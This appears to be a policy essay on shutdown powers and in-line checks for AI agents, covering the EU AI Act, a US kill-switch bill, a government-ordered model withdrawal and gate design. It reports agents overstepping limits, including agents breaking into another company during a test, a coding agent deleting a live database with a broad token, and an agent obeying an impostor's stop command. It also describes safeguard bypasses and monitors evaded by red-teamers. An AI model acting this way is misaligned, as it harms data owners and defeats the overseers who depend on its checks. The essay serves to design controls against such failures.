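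Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used these powers, because its AI Office publishes nothing about them.

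Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the market, so it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI says the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was internal and that it never placed the model on the market. If so, the Commission might have had no model to recall while the agents were running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9917, would create a power to order a running AI system to stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to The Next Web, it was still in committee on 2 September.

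The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The homeland security secretary could change these definitions by rule.

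The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a risky account or type of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup. This is sensible because a milder measure needs less evidence to justify it.

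To issue an emergency order, the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of the system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
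- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify users as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

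The bill's sponsors presented it as a response to the Hugging Face incident, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But the draft might not have covered that incident. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents broke into another company. But the definition of a covered company also refers to technology it makes available to others, which may exclude an unreleased model. Congress could fix both problems by stating that the law covers internal systems and any test that affects outsiders.

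The draft also allows an order only after an incident has occurred, not on a credible warning alone. It therefore probably wouldn't have authorised the government's action against Fable 5, which followed the discovery of a weakness rather than any known harm.

Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would strongly deter it. One that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay for a while. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which might matter more for the largest companies.

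### How the US government stopped Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Some reports say that it took the model down within 90 minutes of the government's demand, but the 90 minutes was a deadline that Anthropic missed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own statements give this sequence:

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
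|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials how its researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By an Anthropic source's account, the government gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
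| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The models went offline about nine hours after the phone call and just over four and a half hours after the directive. Part of the delay came from a disagreement about whether to stop them, which a faster switch would not have resolved.

The directive barred foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, but it did not order a complete shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

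### The arguments for and against the withdrawal

The government argued that Anthropic had released an unusually capable model behind safeguards that someone had already bypassed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Officials described export controls as a last resort after hours of discussion. They also accused the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cyber security (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

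There may have been another reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong the suspicion was.

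Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it.

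Anthropic assessed what this particular bypass had exposed, while officials were also worried about what the model could do if someone found a broader one. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable. Both sides could be right, since a harmless bypass may still be a sign that a more serious one is possible.

On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better argument about the bypass itself, though much of that evidence comes from its own tests. The wider worry was reasonable, but it existed before Amazon called. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected. If the model was too dangerous to release with imperfect safeguards, officials should have objected before 9 June, when a delay would have disrupted far fewer people.

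Lawyers also disagreed about the government's authority. Just Security, a law and policy journal, considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain activities, which the department has often done for exports of chip technology to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), calls the directive's legal footing "very shaky".

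Someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that such access counts as a "release" of controlled technology, even if a user might train another model on the answers. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's broader objection that no coherent framework governs when or by what standard the government should use its power.

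### What a wrongful shutdown costs

The earlier rule for automatic triggers also applies to governments. A stop is worthwhile when the chance of real danger exceeds $C/(C+H)$, where $C$ is the loss from stopping a safe system and $H$ is the harm the stop would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the model could do.

Suppose withdrawing a model costs $100 million and attackers could use it to do $1 billion of damage (both figures are invented). If the attackers have no other model to use, withdrawal is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 9%. If they could do 90% of the damage with other models, withdrawal would prevent only $100 million of harm, and the chance would have to exceed 50%. If other models were equally useful to them, no level of evidence would justify the cost.

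The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) similarly proposes that no US model with private weights be restricted until someone shows that the dangerous capability isn't already available in foreign or open-weight systems. Otherwise, the restriction may push users towards models that no US authority can monitor or switch off. This is a good test for a long restriction, but an emergency may leave no time for it. A government could order a stop of a few days on weaker evidence, then have to meet this test to extend it.

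Some effects of the June withdrawal are hard to measure in money. Cyber-defenders lost Mythos 5, a tool for finding weaknesses before criminals do, so a longer stop might have increased the risk it was meant to reduce. A British member of parliament, Al Carns, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Politicians in France called for AI that other countries couldn't switch off. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government, which would make the next real danger harder to detect.

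Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale rates a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have given both sides in June specific criteria to argue about. It would still need a rule for which scores justify a withdrawal, and an independent assessor so that the companies aren't judging their own models.

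### Why a stop command needs authentication

If anyone can stop an agent, anyone can sabotage it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down for an impostor, which is the example Perez gave earlier. The system that receives a stop command therefore has to check who sent it and whether that person has the authority to stop that agent. The harness or another program outside the model should make these checks, because a model may accept a display name or a confident tone as proof.

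A digital signature can show that a command came from someone who holds the right key. An attacker could still record a genuine command and resend it later, so each command also needs a unique number and an expiry time. The key has to be kept secure, but responders must be able to log in and use it at any hour to stop the system.

How strictly a command is checked should depend on how much harm a false one could do. Pausing one session for ten minutes causes little harm, so a company might let any employee do it and penalise misuse afterwards. London's transport authority similarly fines people who activate an emergency system without reasonable cause. Shutting down a service with millions of users could reasonably require two authorised people.

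Limiting what a stop command can do also helps. If the command could only have paused the agent in *Agents of Chaos*, the impostor would have caused an interruption rather than a loss of files and privileges. Deleting data, transferring control and restarting should each require separate permission and stronger checks than pausing.

A signed order isn't necessarily justified. Anthropic complied with the June directive but objected to the process and the facts behind the directive. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a clear and fair statutory process based on technical facts. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company obey an order before contesting it, which is reasonable in an emergency if the review is quick and the order can't last indefinitely.

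### Missing rules for a restart

None of the instruments Perez surveyed fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. A premature restart can undo a successful stop. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after repairing the package service, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.

The return of Fable 5 was more careful. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department first let a limited number of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that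 the controls had been lifted.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so users got the model back with more wrongful refusals. In return, they got protection against a technique that Anthropic considered harmless. That trade-off may have been acceptable as a way to end the dispute, but it is weak evidence that the original stop was necessary.

No published rule had specified what Anthropic needed to prove. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, in a post that Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reproduces. Approval before release resembles a licence, although an executive order from earlier that month expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, published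 a proposal for a statutory agency that would review the security of AI models and have purpose-built emergency powers.

The AI Kill Switch Act also has no procedure for lifting an order once a company has fixed the problem. The 48-hour deadline for asking the secretary to reconsider will often pass before anyone has found the cause. A company that finished the repair on day 20 could still go to court, but the bill doesn't require judges to consider whether the system is now safe. A time limit like the one on emergency environmental orders would help, because the government would have to justify a longer stop with current evidence.

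A restart rule for agents would also have to cover the work they left behind. Before restoring access, someone should confirm that the cause is fixed, that no copy is still running, and that scheduled jobs and half-finished transactions are safe to resume. The agent could then return with limited permissions, a few tasks and closer monitoring. The person who approves the restart should not be someone whose project depends on it. Clearing a stop command should never restart the agent automatically.

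## When should in-line refusal come before human approval and shutdown?

In-line refusal should come first when an action is quick or hard to undo and a rule or reviewer model can reliably detect the dangerous cases. When the danger depends on what someone meant, the check should hold the action until a person decides. Shutdown is still necessary for whatever gets past both. The case for this order is strong for payments and deletions but much weaker for open-ended work, where even a good check often can't distinguish a harmful action from a useful one.

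### The argument and its missing premise

The case for putting in-line refusal first has four premises:

1. Some harmful actions are over before a person can react.
2. Nobody can undo certain kinds of harm.
3. A check that blocks an action before it takes effect doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm later.
4. People can't give proper attention to every action an agent takes.

Speed, irreversibility and the advantage of checking early are all reasons not to rely on shutdown, which starts only after something has gone wrong. These reasons don't apply to human approval, because the agent can't act until the reviewer gives permission. The only reason to prefer an automatic check to a human reviewer is that people's attention is limited.

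The conclusion also depends on a fifth premise, that the check catches enough dangerous actions without blocking too much useful work. A rule that caps payments meets this condition, but Claude Code's reviewer model did not on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues designed, where it blocked safe actions slightly more often than unsafe ones.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. The company's founder said the deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

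Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a single delete request. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers narrower ones. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, as it would for any program with a valid token.

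Someone watching the agent would have had almost no chance to intervene. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to decide even on the plainest screen. So the premise about speed holds for a single destructive command.

The premise about irreversibility needs more qualification. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, but it later restored everything. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster.

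If someone had deleted the same database through Railway's website, the customer would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older programming interface that had no such delay. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the backups. Whether a deletion is permanent therefore depends partly on how the system is designed. An advantage of a delay over a check is that nobody has to judge which deletions are dangerous.

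A delay only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, and the data is permanently lost before most staff are back at work. Some actions also can't have an undo period. For example, a confidential email can't be made secret again once a stranger has read it.

A hosting company can also put a check in its own tools, where it works even if the customer's harness has none. Railway's documentation describes a file-deletion command that won't run for an AI agent, so a person has to run it. The check protects files only when the agent tries to delete them with that command. In the PocketOS case, Railway already had safeguards on its website, but the agent's request didn't pass through them.

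### Predicting harm instead of detecting it

An in-line check can block an action before it does any harm, so nobody has to detect the harm afterwards. But the check has to predict the harm from the proposed action alone, which is weaker evidence than observed consequences. For example, 1,000 missing records detected by a monitor are better evidence of a problem than a command to run a clean-up script. Deciding on the weaker evidence is worthwhile if the damage would be permanent.

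An exact rule avoids this problem. The gate in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* made no mistakes because it only had to look up whether verification had succeeded. The paper compares the gate to a "shield" in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Training can make such a system more likely to behave safely, while a shield removes unsafe actions from its options.

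A correct verdict can also be out of date by the time the action runs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists several ways this can happen: the evidence expires, the state of the system changes or a new policy replaces the old one. Suppose a check confirms that a folder holds only temporary files, but a colleague saves her only copy of a report there before the deletion runs. To prevent this, the harness has to repeat the check immediately before the deletion or lock the folder between the check and the deletion.

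### Deciding which actions people see

Approval fatigue is good evidence that people can't review everything. That is a reason to choose carefully what they review, but it doesn't show that an automatic check should make every decision. *SAFETY SENTRY* therefore gives its reviewer model three options: execute the action, ask the user, or refuse. The model should refuse actions that are unacceptable whatever the user intended, and ask about acceptable ones whose purpose or target is unclear. A check that can only label actions "safe" or "unsafe" can't distinguish between these two groups.

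The model assigns a probability to each option: $p_E$ for executing, $p_A$ for asking and $p_R$ for refusing. If refusing is the most probable, the software refuses. Otherwise it calculates

$$q = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

and executes the action if $q$ is at least as high as a threshold that the operator sets. For example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $q$ is 0.625. An app for personal notes with a threshold of 0.5 would go ahead, while a hospital records system with a threshold of 0.8 would ask. The operator can make the system ask more or less often in this way, but can't turn a refusal into permission.

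Choosing among the three options is hard. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special training for the task, chose correctly about 70–73% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should have executed, but it executed more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about. The paper's own model made few errors of either kind, including on an email service left out of its training.

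About a third of the actions in the main test needed a question, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. If only one action in 100 needed a question, a model that also asked about 5% of the others would ask roughly five unnecessary questions for every useful one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending stock orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight agreed to the regulator's order without admitting or denying its findings.

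Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. The company was adding code for a trading programme that started that morning, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never removed it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted filled shares and signalled Power Peg to stop, and didn't test the function again.

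In the days before the launch, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying over the new code, and nobody checked his work. When orders for the new programme reached that server, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without counting how many shares Knight had already bought or sold.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had to buy back.

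Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account. But the monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit, and showed inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

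Engineers then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, so Power Peg started running on those as well. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

People at Knight saw the positions early on and had time to disconnect the router, so the harm wasn't too fast for them to stop. The main problem was the decision, as at OpenAI in June 2026. Knight is better evidence that people under pressure can misunderstand a fault and make it worse, and that an automatic limit can spare them the decision.

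Two missing checks would have helped most. The first would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and could have refused the first child order that exceeded what the customer had asked for. The second would have automatically blocked further orders once the firm's total exposure reached a limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order.

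The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at that pace the account would have passed its limit within the first second. A hypothetical company-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

### A rule that Knight was already supposed to follow

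The SEC already required such checks before the accident. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published in the Federal Register, contains the requirement, Rule 15c3-5, which took effect for most purposes in July 2011. The controls must be automatic and work before the trade, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra. Under SEC guidance, they must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders outside reasonable limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates. The price and size limits apply to single orders and to orders over a short period.

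In addition to in-line refusal, the rule requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades and that the firm review its controls regularly. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, with limited exceptions, so a customer who wants to trade faster can't turn them off.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, so its checks missed an error that arose inside the router. When the compliance department assessed the firm's controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

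A legal duty to install a check doesn't seem to guarantee that a firm will put it where it's needed. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. It fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case over its 2012 losses, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

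### How far trading resembles an AI agent's work

Where a check is placed matters just as much for AI agents. A person may approve an agent's plan, but the agent can still make a mistake when it turns the plan into tool calls. Approving the plan is like Knight's checks on incoming orders, and a gate on each tool call is like the check on outgoing orders that Knight lacked.

Some limits for agents are as easy to write as the ones Knight lacked. An operator can cap how many files an agent deletes in an hour, how many people it emails or how much it spends in a day. Such a cap doesn't require understanding the task. It wouldn't have saved PocketOS, because a single request did all the damage there, but a rule against deleting live databases could have.

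Most of an agent's work is harder to limit in this way. A stock order has a price and a quantity, and the customer's order fixes the correct total. But a request to "tidy up the customer records" doesn't specify how many records should remain, or which ones. A limit of 100 deletions would block a proper clean-up of 5,000 duplicates, yet allow the agent to delete the records of the company's 50 best customers.

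Knight's router also didn't look for another route when blocked, but an agent often does. A broker can put a check on each connection to an exchange, but an agent with a command line and internet access may find a route that nobody thought to guard. Several organisations usually control different parts of an agent's environment, so there may be no firm that can take exclusive control of the checks.

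Knight therefore supports in-line refusal for the parts of an agent's work that someone can count or list. It gives little reason to trust a reviewer model to decide whether an ambiguous action is what the user wanted.

### Automation that is wrong and has the power to act

A gate is also an automatic system with the power to act, and it can be wrong. In slides on misbehaving AI agents, Woods (2025) uses the phrase "strong and wrong" from his work with fellow safety researcher Sidney Dekker. They call a system "strong" when it has the authority to act on its own. They consider it even more dangerous when it is also "silent", meaning that people can't easily see what it is doing or why.

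Woods traces the problem to a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the world its data describes, but can't detect when the real world is different.

Dekker and Woods's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added a system that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the nose appeared to be too high. The system relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the system pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally, and it could do so again five seconds after each activation ended. The crew in the first accident didn't know the system existed. The two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

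The 737 MAX example supports limits on AI agents, which also act on information that may be false. But the system on the 737 MAX was itself a safeguard, so the example is also a warning that gates can act on false information. If a database of live customer data is mislabeled "test", a gate that permits deletions in test databases will let the agent delete it. If a test database is mislabeled as live, the gate will refuse every legitimate deletion there.

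A gate that can only block actions is less dangerous than the system on the 737 MAX. If the gate can rewrite tool calls or steer the agent towards an alternative, it can itself do more harm.

Dekker and Woods want designers to make automation easier for people to understand and redirect. For a gate, this would mean showing which rule caused a refusal and which record the rule relied on. The gate should also warn someone when its sources disagree, for instance when a database labelled "test" receives thousands of customer orders a day. The 737 MAX had an alert for disagreement between its sensors, but the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

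### Cases that nobody foresaw

Rules can only cover situations that someone thought of in advance. A common solution is to have the gate block anything not on its list or refer it to a person for approval. This works well for a new tool, which won't be on the list, but not when an agent uses a familiar tool in unfamiliar circumstances, as with the mislabelled database.

Combinations of permitted tools cause similar trouble. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists questions for people who review an agent's permissions, including whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. According to the paper, most organisations that use agents can't currently give a satisfactory answer. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, which a team could check in a few days, but it also has 1,140 groups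 of three, and the order of use may matter too.

A reviewer model can respond to situations that no list of rules describes, but that flexibility makes its decisions harder to predict. It makes sense to use fixed rules for the few outcomes that an organisation never wants and a reviewer model for the rest, with a person deciding when the model's confidence is low.

### When a refusal does harm

In-line refusal is a safe default only if blocking the action does no harm. That was not the case when commercial AI providers blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack on its systems. Hugging Face doesn't consider this an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but it recommends that defenders test a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. This is good advice for a company with the necessary hardware, but a small firm may have to rely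 on a provider that relaxes its restrictions for verified defenders.

Delay can be worse while an attack is under way. Suppose an agent that protects a company's network tries to revoke a stolen password, but the gate requires a person to approve every password change, and that person takes ten minutes to answer. At the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face's systems, one action every 11 seconds, the intruder could take about 55 more actions in that time.

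The company could authorise the agent in advance to revoke a password in an emergency and have someone review the decision afterwards. A wrongly revoked password is a nuisance, but an administrator can issue a new one in minutes. The permission should still have a limit, since an attacker might otherwise trick the agent into locking out the whole company. For example, the agent might be allowed to revoke three passwords before it has to ask.

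### How to contest an automatic refusal

A customer who asks an airline's AI agent for a refund may be entitled to it under an exception that the in-line refusal gate's rules don't cover. A human clerk could listen to the customer's explanation and change her mind, but the gate will refuse the same request every time.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* asks whether a user can contest an action after the agent has completed it, and whether the records show where the information behind it came from. Organisations should be able to answer both questions about refusals too. They would need to record the proposed action, the version of the rule and the data the gate used, and give someone the authority to overturn the refusal by a deadline. The agent shouldn't be able to grant itself an exception.

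Automatic decisions are sometimes no harder to contest than human ones. A tired reviewer may click "reject" without giving a reason. Uchibeke's gate produces a signed record of each decision, and anyone with the same rule and data can check whether the gate applied the rule correctly. A reviewer model's decision is harder to contest because the reason the model gives may not be what led to the decision.

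People also need to be able to challenge the rule itself. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that keep evidence of why they still use each control and limit, and test whether the limits would catch mistaken orders in different situations. An organisation that uses agents could do the same, so that a $5,000 payment cap doesn't stay for years because nobody remembers who chose it.

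### When two checks miss the same actions

Adding a second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If a gate misses a share $m_1$ of dangerous actions, and a reviewer misses a share $m_{2|1}$ of those particular actions, the share that passes both is

$$m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

Suppose the gate misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous actions. If the reviewer misses 30% of those, 30 actions get through, or 3% of the original 1,000. But if both checks have similar weaknesses, the reviewer might miss 80% of what the gate missed. Then 80 actions get through, or 8%, which is only slightly better than the 10% that would get through with the gate alone.

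| | Reviewer fails independently | Reviewer has similar weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the gate | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by both | 30 | 80 |
| Share that passes both | 3% | 8% |

A separate test of the reviewer may not reveal the difference. If the reviewer misses 220 of the 900 actions that the gate catches and 80 of the 100 that the gate misses, its overall miss rate is still 30%. The company has to test the reviewer on many of the actions that the gate misses. If it tests only ten and the reviewer misses eight, the reviewer's true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

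Repeating the same check may also achieve little. A monitor that catches 35% of attacks in a single attempt would catch almost 99% at least once in ten independent attempts. In the test of Anthropic's monitor that Axios reported, ten attempts caught only 50%. Anthropic had METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, attack its defences for three weeks. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, which shows the value of a tester who doesn't share the developer's assumptions.

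A reviewer model that is the same as the agent's model, or closely related to it, may well make the same mistakes. If the agent wrongly assumes that "clean up" includes the archive, the reviewer may assume so too. Using another company's model may help, but giving the reviewer different information probably helps more. Wu and colleagues, for example, gave their reviewer a report of a command's actual effects. A cap on deletions doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the request.

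A human approver can miss the same problems as the reviewer model if her screen shows only the information the model was given. She may also be less careful if she knows the action has already passed an automatic check.

Independent checks block more harmless actions than checks whose mistakes overlap. If either of two checks can block an action, and they wrongly block 1% and 2% of harmless actions, together they block almost 3% when their mistakes are independent. They would block only 2% if the second check blocked every harmless action that the first did.

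### Which control fits which action

Shutdown should come after the other controls because it is the most disruptive. Check Point calls the kill switch a last resort, according to ETN, because it also interrupts useful work, such as a software migration or a customer's request. But some dangerous actions will get past any in-line check and any human reviewer. Perez argues that the law should treat failures in complex AI systems as normal and plan for the stop mechanism itself to fail.

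Which control should come first depends on how quickly an action does harm, whether someone can reverse it, and how hard it is to tell a dangerous case from a harmless one. The examples below run from easiest to hardest to control.

| Action | Speed of harm | Can someone reverse it? | Ambiguity | First control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft under version control | Seconds | Yes, easily | Varies | Human supervision, with an undo function | Waiting for approval would cost more than repairing mistakes |
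| Send a payment above a fixed limit | Seconds | Often not | Low | In-line refusal by a fixed rule | The rule can decide exactly, and a person can make an exception |
| Delete a live database | Seconds | Only with backups or a delay | Medium | In-line hold, then human approval and delayed deletion | Such deletions are rare enough for careful review, and the delay covers a reviewer's mistake |
| Email a report based on confidential records to an outsider | Immediate | No | High | Reviewer model, then approval by the person who set the task | The model can stop obvious leaks, but the person knows what the recipient should receive |
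| Probe many computers during a security test | Minutes to days | Partly | High for each step | In-line block on targets outside the test, with an automatic pause for unusual patterns | A list can define the permitted targets, while harm from permitted steps may become visible only over time |
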